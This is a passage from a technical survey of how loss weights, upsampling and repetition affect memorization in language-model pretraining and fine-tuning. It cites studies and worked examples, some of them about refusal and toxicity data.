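| 1,000 | 20.0 | 1.00 | 0.025 | 50 |

The effective weight cannot exceed 50, because at 50 the rare sequence accounts for the entire step. Raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 therefore adds almost nothing to what the model learns from the rare sequence but removes most of what it would have learned from the rest of the batch.

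If the same sequence appeared in 100 different batches instead, clipping would not affect any of them. Each appearance would contribute up to 0.02, and the other text would keep its full influence.

Clipping helps here by preventing the worst overshooting. It preserves the balance between examples within a batch, but limits that batch's influence relative to other batches.

### What Adam does to a large weight

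Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step. If every gradient that reaches a parameter has the same weight, that weight scales the numerator and the denominator equally and cancels out, except for a small effect from the stability constant in the denominator.

This matters most for a parameter that only the rare example affects. With the common decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95 for the two averages, a single appearance moves such a parameter by a total of about 5.8 times the learning rate. Giving the example a weight of 100 doesn't change that distance, but 100 widely spaced appearances would move the parameter about 100 times as far if the gradient kept pointing in the same direction.

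For a parameter that other text also affects, a larger weight on a rare example increases the update, but only up to a limit. A very large weighted gradient also raises Adam's running average of squared gradients, which makes the parameter's updates smaller for many steps afterward. Clipping the gradient before Adam's update, as is usual, reduces this effect.

The weight has more influence when every batch contains upweighted text, because weighted and unweighted examples then contribute to the same averages and the weight still changes their relative contributions.

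### The number of passes belongs to the subset

The usual description of pretraining as "single-pass" or "1.7 epochs" is an average over the corpus. It can hide many passes over a small part of it. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, calculate the number for each source separately:

passes over a subset = its share of training tokens × total training tokens / its unique tokens.

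Suppose a developer has one million tokens of a rare behavior and wants them to make up 0.01% of a trillion-token run. That share is 100 million tokens, so the model must see each rare token 100 times. Averaged over the whole corpus, the model still sees each token 1.0001 times.

With 10 million unique tokens, the same share would take 10 passes, and with 100 million it would take one. Upsampling therefore requires repetition only when the developer runs out of new examples.

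A large model could easily memorize the one-million-token subset. By the earlier estimates of 2.5 bits per token and 3.6 bits per parameter, about 700,000 parameters could store it, which is less than 0.01% of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model.

A loss weight of 100 would avoid this repetition because the model would train on each rare example only once. However, the gradients would be noisier, and gradient clipping and Adam would limit the weight's effect.

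### How repetition affects the rest of the model

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of repeating a small subset of the training data. They trained models on 100 billion tokens and, in their main runs, took 90% from unique text and 10% from a smaller, repeated subset. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times raised an 800-million-parameter model's test loss to about that of a model half its size.

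The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, roughly where training loss on the repeated text approached zero. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorizing the subset at that point takes up much of the model's capacity. If the repeated text stays at 10% of training tokens, a much smaller subset takes less capacity to memorize, and the model sees a much larger one too few times to memorize it.

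Repetition especially harmed models' ability to copy text from earlier in the context. With only 3% of tokens repeated, models trained at the most harmful repeat count copied about as well as models a third of their size, although their overall loss was only slightly worse.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, scaling the amount of training data to model size. They again found the most damage at intermediate repeat counts. The worst case was about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens for a model with 34 million parameters, and about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens for one with 344 million. The larger model's loss matched that of a model trained without repeats on 67% of the compute.

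Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a power law in which the most damaging number of repeats is almost inversely proportional to model size. Extrapolated to 8 billion parameters, the law gives about 7 repeats. This is a rough estimate, and they caution against using the law for exact predictions in very large models.

Upsampling a tiny subset would probably do little harm to a model's general ability. In the worst cases above, repeated text took up 10% of training, a thousand times the share in the example of one million rare tokens. Chai and Xiong estimated how the harm depends on the repeated share and the number of repeats. By their fit, reducing the share from 10% to 0.01% at the same repeat count would reduce the harm about 2,000-fold. The exact factor is uncertain because the fit comes from models with 45 million parameters and at most 32 repeats. The more likely problem is that extra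 passes over the rare examples stop improving the rare behavior.

### When more passes stop helping

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found that up to about four passes over a dataset were almost as useful as new data. Additional passes brought worthwhile gains until about the 16th, and the gains ended at around 40. Their experiments repeated the entire dataset.

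A scarce source can be repeated more times if the rest of the training text is new. In more than 2,000 runs, Sedova and colleagues mixed limited amounts of German, mathematics and other target text with abundant general text. The number of passes that gave the lowest loss on new target text rose with the length of training, reaching 15 to 20, and was even higher for some very small sources. Passes beyond that number raised the loss. Overfitting began at about the same number of passes whether the target text was repeated because it made up a larger share of the training mix or because there was less of it.

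They account for the declining value of repeated text by replacing r passes with an effective number,

1 + r₁ · (1 − exp(−(r − 1)/r₁)),

where r₁ is a constant fitted to the data. If r₁ were 15, for example, 100 passes would be worth about as much as 16 passes over new text of the same kind. Another 100 passes would add almost nothing. This part of the formula never falls, so it does not describe the harm from overfitting. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* adds a separate overfitting cost, which grows faster than in proportion to the number of repeats.

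Larger models reach the limit of useful repetition after fewer passes. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, repeated 100 million tokens from a mathematical and scientific collection and mixed them with general web text, with the repeated source making up 80% of training. For a model with 50 million parameters, 16 passes gave a lower loss than 8. For one with 520 million, 8 passes gave a loss about 0.5 nats lower than 16, even though the run was half as long. A developer who chose the number of passes using a small model could therefore repeat a rare source far too often when training a large one.

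### Whether upsampling recreates the vanishing effect

Upsampling a small subset can recreate the main conditions of the vanishing effect: many passes over fixed examples, enough capacity to memorize them, and a training loss close to zero. Hernandez and colleagues found that the loss on repeated text approached zero in models that saw most of their other text only once. These models almost interpolated the repeated subset, but not the corpus as a whole.

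Once the model has memorized a passage, giving it more weight or repeating it more often has little further effect. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the score of the correct token has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model predicts each token in the passage with 99.9% probability, the gradient has size 0.001. A weight of 100 raises this to only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an unweighted token predicted with 50% probability. Adding copies doesn't help much either, because each copy contributes the same small gradient.

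Pretraining only partly matches the original classifier experiments, in which the networks fitted their entire training set and then trained for hundreds more epochs. In pretraining, the rest of the corpus keeps changing the parameters. If those changes make the model worse at predicting a memorized passage, the gradient on that passage grows again, and more copies or a larger weight can then help the model retain it.

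Emphasis also keeps its effect where the rare examples share contexts with other text, because repetition tilts the probabilities there as a weight would.

Additional passes can also worsen predictions on new text of the same kind. None of these studies varied a loss weight on a subset the model had already memorized during pretraining, so there is no direct measurement of how quickly the weight would lose its influence on that subset.

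A model takes longer to fit a repeated subset when the examples vary between repeats. Chai and Xiong changed how the tokenizer split the text on each pass, so the model saw the same words as different tokens. This cut the increase in held-out loss between 4 and 16 epochs from 0.218 to 0.054 bits per byte, but slightly raised the loss when there were few repeats.

New examples are better still, even if their quality is somewhat lower. Sedova and colleagues compared repeating the top 1% of web documents, as ranked by a quality filter, with using a selection from about the top 10%. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss on high-quality text was 2.80 with the narrow selection and 2.33 with the broad one.

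## How quickly does fine-tuning memorize a small dataset?

Fine-tuning can memorize a small dataset within a few dozen epochs. In the most detailed measurements so far, models' top prediction was correct for about three-quarters of training tokens after one epoch, 98% after 16 and essentially all after 32. General-purpose fine-tuning usually stops after two or three epochs, but developers often train for longer on small curated datasets.

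### Why a small dataset is easy to fit

Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model on prompts paired with the responses it should give. Usually only the response tokens count toward the loss. As in a pretraining corpus, nearly every long context has just one continuation, so a model with enough capacity can keep reducing its training loss toward zero.

Unlike a pretraining corpus, a fine-tuning set is usually small enough for the model to store. By the earlier estimates, 1,000 refusals of 200 tokens each would take up about 140,000 parameters, or 0.002% of an 8-billion-parameter model. Capacity therefore rarely limits memorization, which depends mostly on how many times the model trains on each example.

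### Three milestones

A model can be said to have "memorized" its training data at three quite different points. The earliest is full token accuracy, when the model ranks every training token first. This only requires each margin to be above zero. A token with a probability of 40% ranks first if every other token is less likely, but its loss is still 0.92 nats.

Near-zero training loss is more demanding, because the model must give almost every training token a probability close to 1.

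Finally, the parameters approach the max-margin direction. Only this convergence removes the effect of loss weights on a fitted dataset, and it can happen long after the loss looks negligible. In the two-message example, a weight of 10 made the margins differ by about 2.3. The table compares that difference with the margin of a token that has only one serious alternative.

| Loss on the token (nats) | Probability of the correct token | Margin | Gap of 2.3 as a share of the margin |
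|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.4 | 530% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2.3 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 4.6 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 6.9 | 33% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9999% | 13.8 | 17% |

Most developers would consider the token memorized at a loss of 0.01, but the gap is still half the margin. Under plain gradient descent, each tenfold reduction in loss takes roughly ten times as many steps. Adam can be faster because it rescales shrinking gradients, but under either optimizer the margins eventually stop growing if the learning rate decays toward zero.

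### Memorization epoch by epoch

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze et al., 2026) measures how token accuracy rises with repetition. The researchers fine-tuned three pretrained models on long reasoning traces, in which a stronger model works through a problem before answering. The traces, each at most 10,000 tokens long, came from the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data and covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation.

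The researchers drew nested subsets of 200 to 51,200 traces and trained on them for 1 to 256 epochs, with at most 51,200 updates per run. Each update used a single trace, so one epoch on 51,200 traces took as many updates as 128 epochs on 400. Every run started from the original pretrained model, used no weight decay, and had its own cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve. The researchers chose the learning rates using the single-epoch runs, so the settings did not favor repetition.

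The table shows the runs with the full 51,200 updates. Token accuracy is measured on a fixed set of 200 training traces, and the score is the average accuracy on two mathematics competitions (AIME 2024 and 2025) and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. All results are percentages.

| Epochs | Traces | Olmo3-7B: token accuracy | Olmo3-7B: score | Qwen3-8B: token accuracy | Qwen3-8B: score | Qwen3-4B: token accuracy | Qwen3-4B: score |
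|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7 | 17.2 | 76.6 | 15.0 | 76.6 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 78.8 | 22.6 | 79.4 | 18.9 | 81.5 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1 | 27.6 | 84.2 | 25.4 | 88.5 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2 | 36.5 | 91.6 | 33.4 | 96.1 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0 | 38.5 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 99.9 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 36.2 | 100.0 | 22.9 |
| 64 | 800 | 100.0 | 38.9 | 100.0 | 34.4 | 100.0 | 18.7 |
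| 128 | 400 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 100.0 | 30.4 | 100.0 | 12.4 |

Token accuracy depended mainly on the number of epochs and hardly at all on dataset size. Sixteen epochs gave Olmo3-7B nearly perfect accuracy whether it trained on 200 traces or 3,200. The smaller Qwen model memorized its data sooner than the larger one, possibly because its learning rate was 50% higher.

Scores rose until the models had nearly memorized their data. Olmo3-7B's scores then stayed about the same, while those of both Qwen models fell. The runs with more epochs also used fewer traces, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that training past memorization is harmful.

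Much of the improvement came from learning to finish answers within the length limit. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers after one epoch and 89% after 32. Among the GPQA answers it finished, 43% were correct after one epoch, 46% after four and 41% after 16. The questions that the one-epoch model finished may have been easier, but these figures give little reason to think that memorization improved the reasoning itself. Training on traces with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on traces with correct ones.

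For Olmo3-7B, training loss approached zero as the number of epochs increased, while the loss on 1,000 held-out traces rose. The longest runs came close to zero training loss and reached a token accuracy of 100.0%. That figure is rounded, so it allows up to one error in every 2,000 tokens, and a single token can determine whether a response becomes a refusal. Kopiczko and colleagues did not measure whether the parameters were approaching a max-margin direction.

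These results may not carry over directly to safety data. Refusals are much shorter than reasoning traces, and many open with the same stock phrases, which a model could learn in one pass. The rest of a refusal may be less predictable than the algebra that fills much of a mathematics trace. A developer would need to measure token accuracy on a safety dataset to know how much of it a model has memorized.

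### How far current recipes go

Most documented pipelines make only a few passes over a large instruction dataset. *Olmo 3* reports two epochs for all supervised fine-tuning. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a later model in the same family, also reports two epochs, on 2.9 million reasoning examples or 2.2 million ordinary instructions. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports three epochs, as does *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025) for a Polish model fine-tuned on more than 20 million instructions. Bielik's loss also weights each example by its quality, a rare documented case of loss weighting in a full fine-tuning pipeline.

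Three epochs are common on smaller datasets too. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) uses three epochs for reasoning, language understanding and safety alignment, because earlier work found this worked best. Models are often trained for more epochs on small reasoning datasets. Kopiczko and colleagues list 5 epochs for s1 and 15 for LIMO, two projects that fine-tuned models on curated reasoning traces.

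The next table estimates how much of its data each recipe would memorize if the rate were the same as for Kopiczko and colleagues' traces. Where they did not test a recipe's exact number of epochs, the range covers the results for the nearest numbers they tested.

| Recipe | Epochs | Token accuracy at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid | 2 | 79–82% |
| Mellum2, Bielik 11B v2 and the safety-alignment recipe | 3 | 79–89% |
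| s1 | 5 | 84–96% |
| LIMO | 15 | 92–99.9% |
| Longest runs by Kopiczko and colleagues | 32 or more | 100% |

By this estimate, recipes with two or three epochs reach neither full token accuracy nor near-zero loss. LIMO probably comes close to full token accuracy, but only runs of about 32 epochs also approach zero loss. The figures for the large pipelines are probably too high because those pipelines use much bigger batches and so make far fewer updates per epoch.

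Training losses measured on a large dataset support this. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on verified solutions to about 500,000 math problems. The training loss leveled off at 0.2 to 0.3 nats on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and at about 0.6 nats on gpt-oss-120b's solutions to the same problems.

Individual tokens differed widely from those averages. After Qwen3-8B had trained on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, about 75% of tokens had a loss below 0.1. The highest losses were mostly on words that steer the reasoning, such as "Perhaps" and "Another". For a representative group of these words, the average loss fell only from 3.5 to 1.5, or a probability of about 22%. The model had learned most of the routine text but not which direction each solution would take next, so reweighting the loss has the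 most room to make a difference on those choices.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, also found that long reasoning traces need repetition. In two runs of 640 updates with the same batch size, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, and one pass over 20,000 gave 48.0%. With 20,480 examples and a cosine schedule, most benchmark scores held steady or kept improving through 16 epochs. Scores fell broadly only when the researchers doubled the learning rate and kept it constant.

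Repetition does not always help, though. *Zipping the Thought* (2026) compares reasoning data with different degrees of compression in the working. With implicit reasoning data, 64 epochs on 6,000 examples gave worse results than one epoch on the same examples.

For more ordinary tasks, overfitting can begin very early. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models on four datasets from business customers, each with 5,000 examples. Validation loss reached its lowest point by about two epochs and then rose through the eighth, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. However, response quality, as scored by an automated judge, held steady or improved. The best number of epochs stayed near two with 15,000 examples.

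As in pretraining, overfitting can begin long before memorization is complete. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, the models' top prediction was still wrong for about a fifth of the training tokens after two epochs. A developer who stops training when validation loss is lowest will therefore usually stop well before the model has memorized the whole dataset.

The weight decay in these pipelines does little to prevent it. Bielik was trained with a weight decay of 0.05 and a learning rate that fell from 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁷. With about 10 billion training tokens, three epochs take roughly 29,000 updates. Over that run, weight decay alone would shrink the parameters by only about 0.5%. The small number of epochs and the falling learning rate do far more to limit how much the margins grow.

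### What slows memorization

Contradictory answers can stop a model from memorizing some tokens. Suppose a dataset contains the same harmful prompt twice, once with a refusal and once with a helpful answer. Each response has 300 tokens, and they differ from the first token on. Without reweighting, the model minimizes its loss on the first token by giving each option a probability of 50%, which leaves a loss of 0.69 nats. It can memorize all the later tokens, because the first token shows which response it is in.

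Averaged over the 300 tokens, the loss would be 0.002 nats, and token accuracy would be 99.8%. The dataset would look memorized even though the model had not yet learned whether to refuse or comply. Averages over whole responses can hide a high loss on the tokens that matter most, so it is better to measure the loss separately on the tokens where responses diverge.

If the two prompts differ slightly in wording, the model can in principle distinguish them and memorize both responses, much as Byrd and Lipton's network memorized flipped labels. This probably takes longer, because an update on one prompt interferes with learning the other's response until the model learns to use the difference in wording. O'Neill and colleagues' datasets had little of this conflict because their pipeline revised each response until it passed the customer's evaluation.

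Low-rank adapters (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune with fewer resources, keep the original parameters fixed and train only small matrices added to them. LoRA seems to slow fitting slightly but not prevent it. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, the adapters had 3% to 13% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning and achieved a median of 98% of its improvement in validation loss after one epoch. They also began to overfit just as early. For an 8-billion-parameter model, even 3% is about 240 million parameters, far more than the 140,000 needed to store the 1,000 refusals.

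How a developer packs the data can matter more. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) trained models to memorize their data in order to test defenses against extraction. It used 50 epochs for full fine-tuning and 20 for LoRA, and the LoRA models still memorized a substantial amount. But packing many short examples into long sequences sharply reduced memorization under LoRA. The examples had at most 25 tokens and the sequences up to 2,048, so each update covered about 80 examples or more. The much smaller number of updates is a likely reason for the drop. Olmo 3 and Bielik also use packing, though their examples are longer.

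Mixing general text into the training data may slow memorization by giving the model time to forget between repeats. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) repeated 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics with different amounts of web text added. With 0.05 billion tokens of web text per pass, accuracy on a mathematics test peaked after about 30 passes. It peaked after about 125 passes with 0.15 billion and about 175 with 0.8 billion. Adding more web text than that made little difference.

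That experiment trained a model with 100 million parameters from scratch, and the peak in test accuracy is only an indirect sign of memorization. The timescale is also very different from that of fine-tuning. Zuo and colleagues found that the model's advantage on text it had already seen faded substantially after another 1 to 5 billion tokens of training. A pass over 1,000 short refusals is only 200,000 tokens, and even with ten times as much general text added, the model would see each refusal again after about 2 million. It would probably forget very little between repeats, so general data may do more to preserve its other abilities than to stop it from memorizing the refusals.

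## How long do weights keep their effect during fine-tuning?

Weights probably keep much of their effect through an ordinary fine-tuning run of two or three epochs. Their influence falls quickly while the model is still fitting its training data and very slowly after that. In BERT, an early language model, extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to lose their influence on a classification task. No one appears to have published the equivalent test on a model that writes text.

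### The speed of fading

The earlier example, with a harmful message at x = 1 and a harmless one at x = −1, has an exact solution for any weight r on the harmful message. With the score ax + b, the exponential loss is

L = r · exp(−(a + b)) + exp(−(a − b)).

As before, the two margins, a + b and a − b, grow to log(1 + 2rt) and log(1 + 2t), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Half their sum is a, and half their difference is b. For large t,

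a ≈ log(2√r · t) and b ≈ ½ · log r.

The score is zero at x = −b/a, so the weight moves the boundary toward the harmless message by

b/a ≈ log r / (2 · log(2√r · t)).

The table gives the values for a weight of 16.

| Training time t | Weighted loss | Slope a | Offset b | Boundary shift b/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 2.3 | 1.20 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.097 | 4.4 | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 6.7 | 1.38 | 0.21 |
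| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 11.3 | 1.39 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 15.9 | 1.39 | 0.09 |

The offset b is close to its final value by t = 10 and does not shrink afterward. The growing slope a only narrows the range of inputs where the offset can change the label.

The shift shrinks mostly early in training. It starts at (r − 1)/(r + 1), or 0.88, and falls by about two-thirds, to 0.31, by t = 10. Training 100,000 times as long reduces it only to 0.09. If two epochs corresponded to t = 100, then 100 epochs would correspond to t = 5,000, and the shift would fall from 0.21 to 0.13.

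The weighted loss in this example is about 1/t, so the training loss roughly shows how far the weights' effect has faded. Soudry and colleagues proved the general version of this relationship for unweighted linear classifiers, which approach the max-margin solution only logarithmically in the loss.

Solving the formula for t gives the time at which the shift has fallen to some value s:

t ≈ ½ · r^((1 − s)/(2s)).

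For a shift of 0.1, the exponent is 4.5. A weight of 2 reaches that shift at about t = 10, a weight of 4 at about 260 and a weight of 16 at about 130,000. A weight of 256 would need about 34 billion, which corresponds to a loss far below what an ordinary fine-tuning run reaches. The effect of mild weights can therefore fade during a run in which extreme weights keep most of theirs.

These times are for plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate, and other optimizers can be much faster. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) shows that a step size inversely proportional to the gradient improves the rate of convergence to the max-margin solution from 1/log t to (log t)/√t. In the two-message example, dividing each step by the current loss makes the slope grow in proportion to t. The shift for a weight of 16 then falls to 0.1 at about t = 14.

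Adam may also make the weights' effect fade sooner than the table suggests. A decaying learning rate has the opposite but weaker influence. For example, a cosine schedule halves the total training time t compared with keeping the learning rate at its peak.

### Models that sample their answers

The boundary shift describes the offset's effect on a model that always picks the more probable label. Language models often sample from their probabilities instead, so the offset also affects the output outside the narrow band.

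Suppose the model labels a new message "harmful" with probability 1/(1 + exp(−score)). Compared with no weighting, and after the same amount of training, a weight of r multiplies the odds of "harmful" at position x by about

r^((1 + x)/2).

This factor does not depend on training time. For a weight of 16, the factor is 16 at the harmful training message, 8 at x = 0.5, 4 at the midpoint and 1 at the harmless training message. The table shows how often a sampling model would wrongly treat a new message at x = 0.5 as harmless.

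| Training time t | Errors without the weight | Errors with a weight of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6% | 0.88% |
| 10,000 | 0.70% | 0.088% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.071% | 0.0088% |

If the model always picked the more probable label, it would label this message correctly in every row, and the weight would seem to have no effect. If it samples the label instead, the weight cuts the error rate to about an eighth in every row. At t = 10,000, this means roughly 900 errors per million such messages instead of 7,000.

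The weight also causes a lasting increase in false alarms. At x = −0.5, on the harmless side, it doubles the odds of a false alarm. At t = 100, the false alarm rate is 12% with the weight and 6.6% without it.

Both differences shrink in absolute terms as the model becomes more confident. Whether they matter depends on how many requests the model handles and how harmful a single error is.

Common sampling settings can remove the remaining difference on this message. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, such as 95%. At t = 100, this would eliminate the weighted model's errors but not the unweighted model's. By t = 10,000, it would eliminate both models' errors.

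*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly reports that models' confidence kept changing after their ranking of the correct token had settled. In five models fine-tuned with LoRA, the last few of ten epochs lowered the loss by a further 8% to 12% without changing that ranking. Such late epochs make little difference if the model always outputs its most likely token, but they change how often sampling picks a different one.

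### More than 100 epochs in BERT

Byrd and Lipton measured how the effect of class weights fades in a pretrained language model. They fine-tuned BERT on the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, and set the weights in powers of 4, favoring either paraphrases or non-paraphrases. During training, they tracked the share of test pairs that each model labeled as paraphrases.

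Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs. With the more extreme weights, the share took over 100 epochs to settle. The weights eventually stopped having a clear effect on it, but a developer who had stopped after three or four epochs would have seen a strong one. All the classifiers reached a test accuracy between 78% and 85%.

In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, models with more extreme weights converged more slowly, as the two-message formula predicts. The number of epochs may not carry over to other recipes, because Byrd and Lipton used plain stochastic gradient descent without weight decay, whereas the standard BERT recipe uses Adam and weight decay. Adam could shorten the time the effect lasts, and strong enough weight decay could preserve some of it indefinitely.

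They found a similarly long delay in small image classifiers trained on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. They gave one class a different weight from the other nine, then scored the models with the same weights on the test images. Weighting improved this score early in training, but the benefit wore off, and some networks took up to 200 epochs to settle. An earlier study by Lipton and others had trained with weights on the same dataset for only 10 epochs. A benefit measured in a short run may therefore disappear in a longer one.

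Most of the fine-tuning recipes described earlier stop well before 100 epochs, but a classifier and a text generator are only roughly comparable. A classifier fits one label per sentence pair, whereas a text generator fits hundreds of tokens per response, and it may fit some of them in the first epoch and others only after dozens.

### A collapse with two possible causes

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, trained BERT for longer than usual on a task closer to safety. The CivilComments dataset has about 269,000 online comments for training, with 7.85 non-toxic comments for every toxic one. They split each class by whether the comment mentions an identity, such as a religion or gender, and scored each model by its accuracy on whichever of the four groups it classified least accurately.

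Training ran for 20 epochs with AdamW and no early stopping, until the training loss was about 0.001. One set of runs multiplied the loss on toxic comments by the class ratio. Another sampled toxic comments more often, so that the average batch contained equal numbers from each class. Both methods raised the worst group's accuracy at first, but it then collapsed and ended no higher than without balancing.

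This pattern could arise if the weights lose their effect as the model approaches the max-margin solution. In the two-message example, a weight of 7.85 moves the boundary by 0.77 at the start of training but by only about 0.12 once the loss reaches 0.001. As the weight lost influence, BERT would label fewer comments as toxic. If the worst group consisted of toxic comments, its accuracy would fall back toward the unweighted level.

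LaBonte and colleagues instead attribute the collapse to overfitting. Balancing makes the model train much harder on each comment in the smaller, toxic group, so over a long run it may memorize those comments instead of learning what makes similar ones toxic.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about the final model. If the weights have lost their effect, the weighted and unweighted models should label nearly all comments the same way. If the weighted model has overfitted, the extra emphasis is still affecting it, but harmfully, so the two models could label many comments differently. Worst-group accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, but comparing the models' labels on individual comments could, as Byrd and Lipton did for images.

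Results on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, do not settle the question either. In Waterbirds, the task is to classify the bird in a photo as a land bird or a water bird. In CelebA, it is to classify a celebrity as blond or not.

| Dataset | Class ratio | Training examples in the smallest group | Epochs | Final training loss | Collapse reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.31:1 | 56 | 100 | 0.0001 | No |
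| CelebA | 5.71:1 | 1,387 | 20 | 0.001 | Yes |
| CivilComments | 7.85:1 | 12,731 | 20 | 0.001 | Yes |

Only the other two datasets showed a collapse; Waterbirds did not. If overfitting to a few examples were the whole explanation, Waterbirds should have been the most vulnerable, because its smallest group has only 56 photos. Fading should also have gone furthest there, since that model trained for the most epochs and reached the lowest loss. The other two datasets had larger class imbalances and therefore larger weights. These gave balancing a larger early benefit that could then be lost, and put more emphasis on each minority example.

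LaBonte and colleagues could largely avoid the collapse by stopping training early, if they tuned the stopping point well. On CivilComments, the best worst-group accuracy, 77.6%, came from removing non-toxic comments until they outnumbered toxic ones 3 to 1, then upsampling the toxic ones. This result fits either explanation, because removing non-toxic comments changes which points determine the max-margin boundary and also reduces how often training repeats the toxic ones.

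BERT did not always fit its training data within 20 epochs. None of the BERT sizes tested reached 100% training accuracy on about 206,000 sentence pairs from MultiNLI, labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first. The slow phase of fading may therefore never begin on a large, difficult dataset.

### Favoring examples the model finds easy

Weights have also changed the results of fine-tuning in models that write text. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, wanted to teach models mathematics without losing their other abilities. They gave example i the weight

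wᵢ = exp(−ℓᵢ/τ),

where ℓᵢ is the pretrained model's loss on the example and τ is the median of those losses. An example with zero loss has weight 1, one at the median has weight 0.37, and one at twice the median has weight 0.14. The weights stay fixed throughout training.

They fine-tuned two models for two epochs on 395,000 math problems. The table compares their method with standard fine-tuning and with an L2 penalty on moving away from the pretrained parameters.

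| Model and method | Learning rate | MMLU | MBPP (coding) | GSM8K (math) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, before fine-tuning | – | 49.59 | 28.40 | 24.49 |
| Gemma 2 2B, standard | 0.00001 | 45.59 | 16.80 | 63.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, L2 penalty | 0.000005 | 48.43 | 24.80 | 62.85 |
| Gemma 2 2B, weighted | 0.000005 | 49.31 | 26.80 | 62.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before fine-tuning | – | 54.34 | 38.00 | 26.01 |
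| Llama 3.2 3B, standard | 0.00002 | 45.29 | 17.80 | 66.95 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, L2 penalty | 0.00001 | 51.28 | 33.60 | 66.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weighted | 0.00001 | 51.86 | 36.00 | 65.58 |

Weighting preserved 10 more points of coding ability than standard fine-tuning in Gemma and 18 more in Llama, but scored about 1 point lower in mathematics. The learning rate may explain much of this. Sanyal and colleagues chose the rate for each method by its math score, and the weighted runs used half the rate of the standard ones. A lower rate by itself keeps a model closer to its starting point.

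The weighted models were trained at the same rate as the models with the L2 penalty and scored only 2.0 and 2.4 points higher on coding. That comparison may understate the effect of the weights, because the penalty also limits forgetting. Adding the weights to LoRA raised Gemma's scores on all three tests in the table, by 1.1 to 3.4 points.

Newer experiments give better evidence that the choice of examples matters. *DRIVE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) retested this weighting method on the same math data with three models of up to 8 billion parameters. The method again preserved general abilities, but it reduced math performance more than before, by 3.0 to 4.6 points.

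The paper's own method recalculates the weights during training. It first gives more weight to examples that were easy for the pretrained model, then gradually shifts toward those that are hard for the current model. It also gives more weight to examples that differ from the rest. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, where the general score averages commonsense reasoning, MMLU and coding.

| Weighting | General score | GSM8K |
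|---|---|---|
| None | 49.51 | 76.91 |
| Sanyal and colleagues' method | 57.00 | 73.90 |
| DRIVE | 57.51 | 77.03 |
| DRIVE, favoring only examples easy for the pretrained model | 58.42 | 73.19 |
| DRIVE, favoring only examples hard for the current model | 52.24 | 79.83 |

Moving the emphasis from easy examples to hard ones raised the math score by 6.6 points and lowered the general score by 6.2, so the weights still had an effect at the end of training.

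Liu and colleagues also shuffled the scores that determine the weights, so that the same values went to different examples. The general score fell by 1.2 points and the math score by 3.2. Reversing the ranking lowered both by about 7 points. A change in the overall size of the updates could not easily produce these differences, although each result comes from a single run.

Some weighting methods give more weight to examples the model has not yet learned. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) weights each question by the share of the model's own sampled answers that are wrong, so the weight falls to zero when every sampled answer is right. With eight samples, that happens 43% of the time for a question the model answers correctly in 90% of attempts. Such a method therefore can't keep extra weight on a behavior once the model has learned it.

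### Weights on prompts and responses

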